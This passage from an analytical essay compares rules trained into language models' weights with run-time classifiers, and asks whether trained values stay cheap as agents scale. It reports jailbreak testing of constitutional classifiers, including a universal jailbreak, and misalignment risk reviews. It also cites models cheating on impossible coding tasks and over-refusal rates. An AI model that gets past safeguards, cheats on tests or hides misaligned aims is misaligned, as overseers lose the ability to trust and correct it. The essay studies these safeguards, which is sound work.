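| Frequency of rule changes | Often a small edit, sometimes a new safe set | A new dataset, training run and validation each time |

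Having more machines favours training only if the machines are alike. Hose and colleagues point out that robots of the same design differ in mass, length and friction. If each robot needs 20 tuning experiments, the tuning work also grows with the number of robots.

The effect of more state variables is harder to predict. The drone has two state variables and the reactor four, yet the drone's MPC took twice as long, probably because it planned 30 steps ahead instead of 10. The number of training examples grows steeply because of the coverage guarantee. Covering the 11 inputs of Nubert and colleagues' robot arm as densely as the reactor's four would take about 10²⁰ examples. They used 50 million without such a guarantee.

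## Are language models' rules carried in their weights or checked at run time?

Engineers can write the constraints in the earlier sections as formulas, such as a minimum distance from a wall. A large language model, which generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, has rules in ordinary language, such as a ban on helping anyone build a biological weapon. Nobody can compute a safe set of conversations or project an answer onto the nearest permitted one. Developers can still train the rules into the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, or have a separate program check each exchange. Anthropic and OpenAI do both.

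A chat model's problem is easier than the car's in one respect, because the model can refuse at any point and so always has a safe action, whereas a car too close to an obstacle to stop in time has none. But a refusal can't take back text the user has already read, and a model that operates a computer may do damage by stopping halfway through a task.

### Training on a written constitution

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its general-access Claude models to behave. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document to generate synthetic training examples and to rank responses. Training on these rankings can make responses that fit the document more likely and others less likely.

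Most of the constitution explains principles, but it also contains a few "hard constraints", including the ban on helping with biological weapons. There the term means a rule the model should follow without exception. It doesn't imply, as it would in control engineering, that anyone has shown the model will never break the rule.

The constitution is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of Claude Opus 4.5's published *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model reads in every conversation. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how a user got Opus 4.5 to reproduce an earlier version that wasn't in its system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, so the model had learned at least some of the document's wording.

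Reading the constitution for every request would be expensive. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, costs $10 per million input tokens, so the constitution's 35,000 tokens would add 35 cents to each request. Caching the processed text would reduce this cost, and training the model on the constitution avoids it. Instructions in the system prompt still use computation in every conversation.

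### Rules the model recalls and reasons about

OpenAI trains its reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, to recall the relevant rules and apply them in those steps. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in its system prompt and have it answer a range of prompts, with reasoning that refers to the rules.
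3. Use a second model, which also has the rules, to filter out poor examples.
4. Remove the rules from the prompts and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answers without them.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that can read the rules.

The fourth step is distillation, in which the expert is the same model given the rules. Like any policy cloned from an expert, the student may deviate from the expert in situations unlike its training examples. The reinforcement learning that follows trains the model on its own outputs, much as DAgger trains a robot in states it has reached itself.

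In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for help evading the police and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, compares it with the policy and refuses. OpenAI contrasts this with training that uses written rules only to label good and bad answers, so the model has to infer the rules from the labels. Claude can reproduce its own constitution, which suggests that this contrast no longer sharply separates OpenAI's methods from Anthropic's.

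Deliberative alignment trains a model to remember its rules so that it doesn't have to look them up for each answer, but the model still has to reason about how to apply them. If recalling and applying a rule takes 200 tokens of reasoning, it costs one cent per answer at Fable 5's price of $50 per million generated tokens. This is much less than the 35 cents it costs to read a document as long as the constitution, but it recurs every time the model deliberates.

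A different model can supply the reasoning that produces the training examples. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses stronger reasoning models to teach weaker ones. The larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, so they supplied better examples. But the paper also attributes unsafe behaviour in the trained models to their base models, so distillation added safer behaviour without fully removing the unsafe behaviour.

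### Safe RLHF and its cost model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains the language model to earn a high reward. A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separates them. A reward model r learns from judgements of helpfulness, and a cost model c learns from judgements of harm. For a prompt x and a response y, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the problem as

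maximise E[ r(x, y) ] subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ d

This is the same expected-cost constraint that researchers use for robots, and training handles it with the same kind of Lagrange multiplier λ. The cost model replaces the cost that an engineer would define by hand for a robot. It scores only finished responses, so training also has to estimate how much each token contributed to the score.

The algorithm adjusts λ using a moving average of recent costs and divides each combined update by 1 + λ, so a large λ shifts the balance towards harmlessness without making the updates very large. At λ = 4, helpfulness gets a fifth of the weight and harmlessness four fifths. A further penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

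As with robots, the constraint adds no computation after training. But it applies to an average over prompts and responses, and in Safe RLHF harmless responses have negative costs. If a harmless response scores −1 and a harmful one scores 9, a model that gives one harmful response in ten has an average cost of zero. It would therefore meet a limit of zero, although the same limit would rule out all violations for a robot whose costs are never negative.

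*BeaverTails* (2023) reports an early test of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B. After this training, the model's responses to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers received lower costs from a cost model. Some of the improvement could have come from exploiting the cost model's errors, as a robot's policy can exploit errors in its safety critic.

Later methods change the constraint or the way training enforces it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that replaces the constraint on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Unlike amortization, the paper's own method leaves the model's weights frozen and adjusts the balance between reward and cost during generation, so changing that balance doesn't require retraining.

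### Classifiers that check the conversation

The main run-time check is a *classifier*, a separate network trained to detect prohibited content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one on the user's input and another on the model's output. Their constitution for the classifiers, which is separate from Claude's, lists permitted and prohibited kinds of content. A language model used it to generate harmful and harmless examples, which were then translated and rephrased.

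The output classifier works much like a safety critic. At every token, it predicts whether the complete response will be harmful. When the prediction passes a threshold, the program stops the response. Stopping is enough, so no learned recovery policy is necessary.

Sharma and colleagues tested how much this check adds to the rules in the weights, using 10,000 synthetic *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get past a model's safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. The prompts included many of the most effective known attacks, so the 14% figure doesn't measure how often the model would refuse ordinary harmful requests.

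The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%, and refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the work, reports that this rise was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it would mean about 19 extra refusals. In a public challenge, one participant found a *universal jailbreak* after five days, a single method that got detailed answers to all eight prohibited questions.

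### Making the check cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that some attacks succeeded because the input and output classifiers each saw only part of the exchange. The paper replaced both with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the output together with the input. This was more accurate but used 50% more computation.

To reduce computation, they first ran a smaller classifier on every exchange and sent only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The smaller classifier uses about a third as much computation as the larger one, and about 10% of traffic goes to the larger one, so the average computation is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of that needed to run the larger classifier on everything. Newer models and a more efficient implementation produced the rest of the saving.

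In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*. As the language model generates text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe needs so few because it reuses activations the main model has already computed.

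| Classifier system | Computation relative to the first row | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% as much computation as Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The percentage depends partly on the size of the model being guarded, since a larger model lowers it even if the classifier hasn't changed.

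The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design, shown in the first row of the table, refused only 0.073% of queries. Compared with that implementation, the drop is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more queries than the two versions before it. These results come from a *shadow deployment*, in which the classifiers ran on real traffic to measure what they would refuse.

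In roughly 1,700 hours of paid attacks, testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system, and no universal jailbreak. The older design had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The final system's lower rate is encouraging, but by itself is weak evidence that the system is harder to break.

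These rates also can't establish a hard constraint. Testing a robot from random starting states can bound its failure rate, but an attacker searches for the inputs that fail and can use them again. One successful method in 198,000 attempts could therefore lead to many harmful answers until the developer blocks it. Disguising a request does have a drawback for the attacker, because it can confuse the model as well as the classifier. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, one such disguise cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%.

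The probe and the external classifier make a better pair than two external classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and classifier's scores on attacks were less closely correlated, even though both were trained on similar data. This may be because the probe reads the main model's activations, while the classifier reads only the text.

### How the two are combined in 2026

Fable 5 has both rules trained into its weights and classifiers that work at run time. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that the classifiers sometimes flagged harmless requests. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, described the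 classifiers as "quite sensitive" based on early examples.

The fallback rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate for the earlier classifiers, because a session can contain many requests. If sessions averaged 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering a filter, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests, still about five times the earlier rate. The new filters cover more subjects, and Anthropic set them conservatively so that it could release the model sooner.

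The company also offers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the classifiers removed, to a small group that includes organisations defending important software. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. Mythos 5, which runs without them, is the company's strongest model for cybersecurity. The restriction on this kind of work is therefore mostly in the classifiers, not the weights.

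Enforcing a rule with a separate run-time filter makes the rule easier to waive or change. Whether a request to find a software flaw is acceptable can depend on who is asking, which the text may not show. A developer can switch off the filter for a customer it has vetted without training another version of the model. The developer can also revise a classifier's constitution and retrain only the classifier, which takes less work than retraining the main model.

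OpenAI also combines the methods, using run-time checks alongside deliberative alignment. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system in which a fast classifier identifies exchanges on sensitive topics and passes them to a second classifier that uses more compute.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced steps to slow the company's work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a pause in the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the aim was to ensure safety and security measures keep up with development. If training alone made the new models refuse dangerous requests reliably, weak filters would not be a reason to hold them back.

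### What safety training takes from performance

Early evidence suggested that larger models lose less ability when developers train them to be safe. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used RLHF to train models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters to be helpful and harmless. Afterwards, the smaller models did worse on standard language tests. The 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models did as well as before when the prompt contained worked examples, and better when it did not. Because the training also rewarded helpfulness, the larger models' gains could hide some loss of ability from the safety training.

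The question came up again with reasoning models, because safety training can disrupt the long chains of steps they use to solve problems. Huang and colleagues (*Safety Tax*, 2025) found that safety training lowered a reasoning model's accuracy on reasoning tests. Accuracy fell much more when the training examples were bare refusals than when they included reasoning.

*STAR-1* (2025) used 1,000 examples in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, works through written policies for eight kinds of harm before answering. Training on them improved safety scores by an average of 40% across four benchmarks and lowered reasoning scores by an average of 1.1% across five tasks. The loss in reasoning performance therefore depends heavily on the training data as well as on the size of the model. A small set of examples that preserve the model's way of reasoning can reduce performance much less than a set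 that trains it to refuse without reasoning first.

OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. Deliberative alignment may explain much of the improvement, but o1 was also a stronger reasoner and used more computation per answer, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

A run-time filter does not change the model's abilities, so it reduces performance only on the requests it stops. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 in the more than 95% of sessions without a fallback. But at launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker fallback model. An average drop in performance therefore hides a difference between users, since a programmer might never notice the filter while a biologist might rarely get an answer from Fable 5.

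### How much assurance the training provides

A filter against misuse doesn't address *misalignment*, in which the model itself pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm because the company's models probably can't do much harm covertly, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely given how Anthropic trains and tests them, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit any remaining harm.

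METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were strong enough. They considered the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

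The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during publication.

An argument from limited capability gives little assurance about the next model. A car that can't go faster than walking pace may be safe with poor brakes, so its safety isn't evidence that the brakes would work with a stronger engine. Anthropic's report lists the possibilities that its models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and that relevant abilities change suddenly as models get larger. Training the rules into the weights may have reduced the risk, but METR did not mainly rely on that training when it judged the risk to be low.

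## Do trained-in constraints show that values become cheap at scale?

Some writers on advanced AI argue that an agent's *values*, meaning whatever it ultimately aims for or refuses to do, need not hold it back as it becomes more capable, so an agent with good values could keep up with one that cares only about growth. There are several separate arguments for this claim, and only one of them involves training. Trained-in constraints seem to support the claim because a network that has learned a rule can follow it with very little computation.

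### Skipping most of the checks

One argument began as a defence of the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Critics object that agents that want resources for their own sake will always be better at acquiring them than agents that want them for something else, such as making paperclips, so competition would leave only the first kind.

Yudkowsky replies in *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, a page last edited in 2017, that both agents need nearly the same planning. An agent that makes paperclips needs matter, and it has to build space probes to find it. Building the probes requires bringing titanium to one place, which may require laying track for a cart. Each step must not interfere with the plans it serves, but by the time the agent is laying track, it can mostly ignore what the titanium is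 for. Any competent planner already handles chains of subgoals like this, even to win a game of Go or walk across a room, so one more goal at the top adds little work.

Yudkowsky therefore expects that most choices need no check against distant consequences. The exceptions are choices with a drastic option, such as building an independent superintelligence whose only goal is to lay track. Even if checking plans against a rich set of values took 5% more computation, the agent could do the extra computation. A subagent that needed less computation but hoarded resources and never gave them back would be useless to it. The 5% is a supposition, though, and the argument doesn't show that it would shrink as the agent grows.

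The agent also has to recognise which choices are the exceptions. When the car from the earlier examples is 200 m from the wall at 20 m/s, nothing it does in the next tenth of a second can make a crash unavoidable, so it doesn't need a full check. But it has to measure its distance to determine that. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers have the same limitation, since the small one still has to run on every exchange.

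### Postponing the values

Another argument is that an agent can compete first and act on its values later. Christiano (2019) named this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, explains it with an agent that wants happiness and a rival that wants paperclips. The agent that wants happiness can copy everything its rival does to gain resources, and differ only in how it uses them afterward.

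The same reasoning applies to two civilisations spreading through space. One wants only to expand, and the other wants to fill the galaxies with people living good lives. The second can send out equally fast probes, with instructions to start creating those lives once there is nothing left to claim. Even if carrying the instructions slowed its probes by one part in a billion, after five billion light-years they would be five light-years behind, about the distance from the Sun to the nearest stars.

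The second civilisation saves effort through deferral rather than amortization, since it hardly acts on its values during the race. The argument therefore covers only values that can wait. It doesn't cover rules about how to behave along the way, such as a rule against lying or a car's constraint against hitting a wall, which must hold the whole time the car is driving.

### The argument from amortization

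The remaining argument is the one that trained-in constraints could support. It needs four premises:

1. An agent can learn its values once, before it acts.
2. The learned form adds little computation to each decision.
3. That computation grows more slowly than the agent's total computation.
4. The learned form stays accurate as the agent becomes more capable.

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Millidge (2024) gives reasons to believe the first two. People write about their values constantly, so a model that learns to predict text also learns a great deal about values with almost no extra training. The reward model in RLHF is often a small network or a single layer on top of a much larger model. Judging is also generally easier than doing. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they are good at getting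 it.

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that the linear probe from the previous section adds less than a thousandth of a percent to the main model's computation, assuming that model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. This figure excludes any extra work the main model does to recognise harm, because the probe only uses the results of that work.

Most of this concerns recognising what is good, not acting on it. Millidge acknowledges this gap and says it is not yet fully clear how training would instil values in an agent, as opposed to knowledge of them. A constraint trained into a robot's policy doesn't have this gap, because the policy chooses the robot's actions.

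### Fixed and proportional overhead

As agents scale, the share of their computation that goes to values could fall or just stay small, depending on how much the computation needed for values grows. Suppose an agent uses 100 units of computation on a decision, including 5 on its values, and its successor uses 1,000. If the values still take 5 units, their share falls from 5% to 0.5%. But if the successor uses its extra computation to consider ten times as many options, and each option needs its own check, the values take 50 units, which is still 5%.

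| How the computation for values grows | Share of 100 units | Share of 1,000 | Share of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| With the square root of the total | 5% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| In proportion to the total | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The share can also rise. If options that are harmless alone can be harmful together, the agent may have to check pairs of them. Ten times as many options give about a hundred times as many pairs, so the checks would take 500 of the 1,000 units.

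Which of these applies depends partly on where the agent makes the check. A chat model can consider many possible answers and check only the one it sends, so thinking longer needn't increase the computation spent on checking. But if a planner screens every candidate action with a critic, as several of the robot systems do, that computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

The critic must also be more accurate when there are more options, because each dangerous option is another chance for it to make a mistake. With ten times as many dangerous options, its error rate has to be about a tenth as high to keep the same level of safety.

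That could take a lot of training. In an earlier post, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge expects amortized systems to have sharply diminishing returns on extra computation and data. For example, if errors fell with the square root of training computation, cutting them tenfold would take a hundred times as much computation. Each decision could then still take little computation, while the computation needed for training grew faster than the agent.

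Gadipudi and colleagues' experiments with robot teams show, on a small scale, that overhead can stay fixed while accuracy falls. Each robot's computing time stayed the same as the team grew, but unfiltered robots collided more often in teams much larger than those in training.

Greater capability may also increase the share of an agent's decisions that need a full check. Yudkowsky's exceptions are decisions with drastic options, and an agent that can design other agents or run a factory has more of those than one that answers questions.

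### Cheap to follow, costly to change

Amortization has another drawback, which appears only when an agent's values change. Millidge (2023), in *Orthogonality is expensive*, compares two kinds of agent. The first has three separate parts: a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function that ranks them, and a planner that searches for the best action. If its designers replace the reward function, the agent can pursue the new goal at once with the same planner. The second has learned a policy that goes straight from situation to action, and a policy trained for one reward may do very badly on another.

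Developers still build the second kind because planning from scratch at every step takes so much computation. An agent trained only on reward can be even more specialised, because it may never learn facts that don't help with its present goal. To be fully flexible, an agent must also keep information that matters only for other goals. Millidge describes a trade-off between efficiency and flexibility, and expects different systems to balance the two differently.

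Agents with amortized values can therefore follow them with little computation, in exchange for some freedom to change them. An engineer who changes a robot's braking limit may have to pay for a new dataset and new tests, so training takes longer to recoup its cost. Values may need revising more often than braking limits because people disagree about them and change their minds. If developers discover after deployment that they trained a model to weigh honesty against kindness badly, they may not be able to fix it by editing a single number.

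The commenters on Millidge's post mostly accept this trade-off but dispute what follows from it. Several point out that the orthogonality thesis only concerns which agents are possible, not whether one agent can switch goals while running, so the difficulty of switching is no evidence against it. Millidge conceded that "orthogonality" was a poor name for the property and suggested "well factoredness". A commenter on a linkpost of *Orthogonality is expensive* adds that goals also affect what an agent knows. An agent with one goal would learn more metallurgy, while an agent with another would learn more about prime numbers. Replacing only the goal would then leave an agent with the wrong expertise.

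Another reply is that large language models keep a limited ability to switch goals. They learn from text by people with all sorts of aims, so they can take up almost any goal a person might plausibly have. This may make their behaviour much easier to change than a robot's policy, since a few sentences in a prompt can be enough.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports an OpenAI experiment on how training affects that flexibility. The researchers rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, then used prompt instructions to steer it towards bad medical advice. Its average score on five health tests fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while an ordinary model's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. Instructions to be a careful medical adviser raised both models' scores by about 0.09. The training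 made the model harder to steer in a harmful direction but left it about as easy to steer in a helpful one.

They also tried to change the model by training it further on bad medical advice. Its score on a general test for misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that hadn't been through reinforcement learning. Some of that resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general, because the comparison model had none of any kind. Resistance to change is useful when someone is trying to corrupt good values, but it would also make wrong values harder to correct, and Jagadeesh and colleagues warn about locking in traits that people don't want.

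### Do learned values stay accurate?

A learned rule is only as reliable as its network's outputs in unfamiliar situations. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge doubts that current networks can generalise accurately arbitrarily far beyond their training data. He sees this as partly a safety advantage, because an agent that only repeats and extends learned behaviour is unlikely to do something completely different from what it did before.

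The advantage is weaker in an agent that also plans. Millidge expects advanced systems to combine learning with planning, as the Go program AlphaGo did when it used learned judgements to guide a search. The search can find actions that nobody would have put in the training data, which must then be scored using the learned values. A more capable planner will find more such actions, including some that score well only because the scoring is wrong. Millidge acknowledges this weakness of reward models in a 2024 post, especially where the policy is much more powerful than the reward model.

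Writers disagree about whether values or abilities generalise better as agents improve. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) treats capabilities generalising better than alignment as a central difficulty. Millidge's 2024 post argues the reverse, because values are simple to learn and judging is easier than doing. A cautious agent can also treat anything it is unsure about as bad, which is a safe response to uncertainty about values but not much help in working out how to achieve something.

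*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), written at the AI company Goodfire, gives a reason to side with Soares. Suppose a model has wrongly learned to expect answers to logarithm problems to start with a 2. Eventually its code will fail or its simulated bridge will behave absurdly, and a capable model will track down the mistake. Now suppose that training meant to make a model kind has also made it want people to depend on it. This desire won't make its code fail. The model may notice the desire, but it will use its existing desires to decide whether to keep it.

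Millidge and the Goodfire post may both be right, because they mostly discuss different things. A model that misunderstands what people value will make wrong predictions about them, and those errors can correct its knowledge of their values without giving it a reason to adopt them. The amortization argument requires the values an agent acts on to stay accurate, so Millidge's evidence supports it less directly than it seems to.

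Jagadeesh and colleagues tested behaviour as well as knowledge. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded good traits, and compared it with a model that received the same amount of ordinary training. The model trained on these conversations did better on 44 of 53 safety and helpfulness tests, most of which other people had built for other purposes. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

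In a second version of the experiment, a model trained only on conversations about health improved on 17 of 19 tests, including ones unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, a large improvement, though it still cheated often. When the researchers kept the full set of trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the gains disappeared on the tests they checked. The model had therefore learned something from the original reward that carried over to new subjects.

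This is good evidence that a model can learn a value in one setting and apply it in another. It is weaker evidence about what happens as models become more capable, because the two models compared had similar ability. OpenAI's newer models scored better on the trait tests than its older ones, but they differed in training as well as capability.

### From a braking distance to a value

The robot experiments also had an easier job than anyone training values would have. Their constraints were mostly specified, measurable and few.

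The car's rule has an exact formula, so an engineer can compute the right action in any state and use it as a training target, but nobody can compute the right answer to "prevent suffering". Jagadeesh and colleagues had a language model write both the conversations and the criteria for judging them. If those criteria are wrong, a network that learns them perfectly will also be wrong, and nobody could tell from its low training error.

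Some goals are also harder to measure than others. A sensor can report the distance to a wall, but a company that wants its product to improve people's lives may find it much easier to count clicks. Carlsmith mentions this as one reason it might be harder to direct an AI at goodness than at other goals. Training an agent on the measurable substitute would make the substitute easy to follow, but wouldn't help anyone who cares about the original goal.

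Values are also more numerous, and they conflict. A robot that must avoid both a wall and a person can stay in states where it avoids both. But a doctor's honesty can hurt a patient, and there may be no action that is both fully honest and fully kind. Jagadeesh and colleagues used 15 traits in 12 subject areas, which makes 180 combinations, but covering every pair of traits in every subject would take 1,260. The amount of training data needed for values could therefore grow much as it does for a robot with more state variables, although a model that generalises well wouldn't need an example of every conflict.

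Some evidence indicates that values have fewer independent parts than such a list implies. Across OpenAI's models, a single factor accounted for 28% of the variation in scores on a large set of alignment tests, compared with the 15% to 21% expected if the tests were unrelated. But the average correlation between two tests was only 0.11, so a model that does well on honesty is only slightly more likely than average to do well on another alignment test.

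Another difficulty is that when an agent replaces its picture of the world with a better one, goals it stated in terms of the old picture may no longer be well defined. *Value generalisation theory of change* calls this *model splintering*. What counts as a wall stays the same as a car becomes more capable. But an agent told to protect people may eventually be able to run detailed simulations of human brains, and its training may not determine whether those simulations count as people. More capable agents can create such cases more often.

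In some respects, though, values may be easier to learn. The robot researchers struggled to find enough examples of near-collisions, whereas people have written a great deal about right and wrong. Many everyday values also tolerate small errors. A slightly tactless answer does little damage, but a car at the edge of its safe set hits the wall if it brakes slightly late. Rules against catastrophic misuse don't have this tolerance, since a single failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

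### Competition between agents with different values

An agent may lose something by having values even if following them takes no extra computation. Carlsmith separates what it takes to direct an AI at certain values from the disadvantages of the values themselves. An agent that refuses to lie will lose deals that it could win only by lying. Amortization can make the refusal instant, but the agent still loses those deals. In the terms used for robots, amortization reduces decision cost but not performance cost.

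A small performance disadvantage can build up if the competition continues for long enough. Suppose two agents start with equal resources. One's resources grow by 10% a year and the other's by 9.9%, because its values rule out a few profitable actions. After 100 years, the second has 91% as much as the first. After 1,000 years, it has 40%. Whether this matters depends on how long the competition lasts and whether the leader can use its advantage to eliminate the other.

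Postponing values doesn't always solve this. Carlsmith's main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wants the galaxy for something else can't copy that strategy without destroying what it wants. It also can't negotiate an end to the waste, because the locust wants to consume resources for its own sake.

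The talk gives other examples that don't require such strange goals. An agent that must protect fragile humans has a weakness its rivals lack. An agent that cares what its successors value must check them before relying on them, which an indifferent agent can skip. This assurance work recurs with every new generation, so "learned once" means once per model.

Values can decide a contest even between equally able agents that both care only about outcomes. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* shows this with a short game. Player A gets 3 if it wins, 2 if B wins, and 0 if both lose. B gets 3 for winning and 0 otherwise. A moves first, then B, and each can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

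If A passes, B will press, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than the 1.5 it expects from passing. That leaves A with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Pressing first would give A 1.8, but surrendering gives it 2, so A surrenders. If B moves first instead, it presses immediately. A has the same button and plays perfectly, but it loses in either order because it cares about avoiding a disaster for both sides and B knows this.

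There are good replies to the worry about competition. A critic who wants to show that strategy-stealing can fail may pick a rival with any possible values, and Carlsmith concedes that this is a little unfair. The worst rivals may never exist, and other agents could agree to prevent anyone from building them. An audience member argued that markets reward goodness, since companies compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets weight preferences by the money behind them, so good values need resources before markets will serve them.

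How much a locust could take also depends on whether attack or defence is easier in space. A commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage, and so expects unrestrained locusts to destroy roughly 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is less willing to rely on such predictions. He thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over this kind of competition, even though that control could itself become oppressive.

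### Which results bear on which premise

The robot and language-model experiments are relevant to all four premises of the amortization argument, but very unevenly.

| Premise | Results that bear on it | How far they support it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can learn its values once | Copied filters, training on written rules, training on traits | Well for stated rules, until the rule, the machine or the model changes |
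| Each decision then takes little extra computation | Timings of policies and probes | Strongly, unless a separate run-time check has to stay |
| The extra computation grows more slowly than the total | Robot teams of different sizes, classifiers guarding larger models | Weakly, since none of them follows one set of values through increasingly capable agents |
| The learned form stays accurate | Critics in unfamiliar conditions, coverage proofs, trait tests in new subjects | Mixed: traits carried over to new subjects, but critics missed dangers and the proofs need exponentially more data as state variables are added |

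Measurements of lost reward or ability bear on whether an agent with those values can compete, but they don't test any of these premises. This applies, for example, when safety training reduces ability less in larger language models than in smaller ones. The agent might be unable to compete even if all four premises were true.
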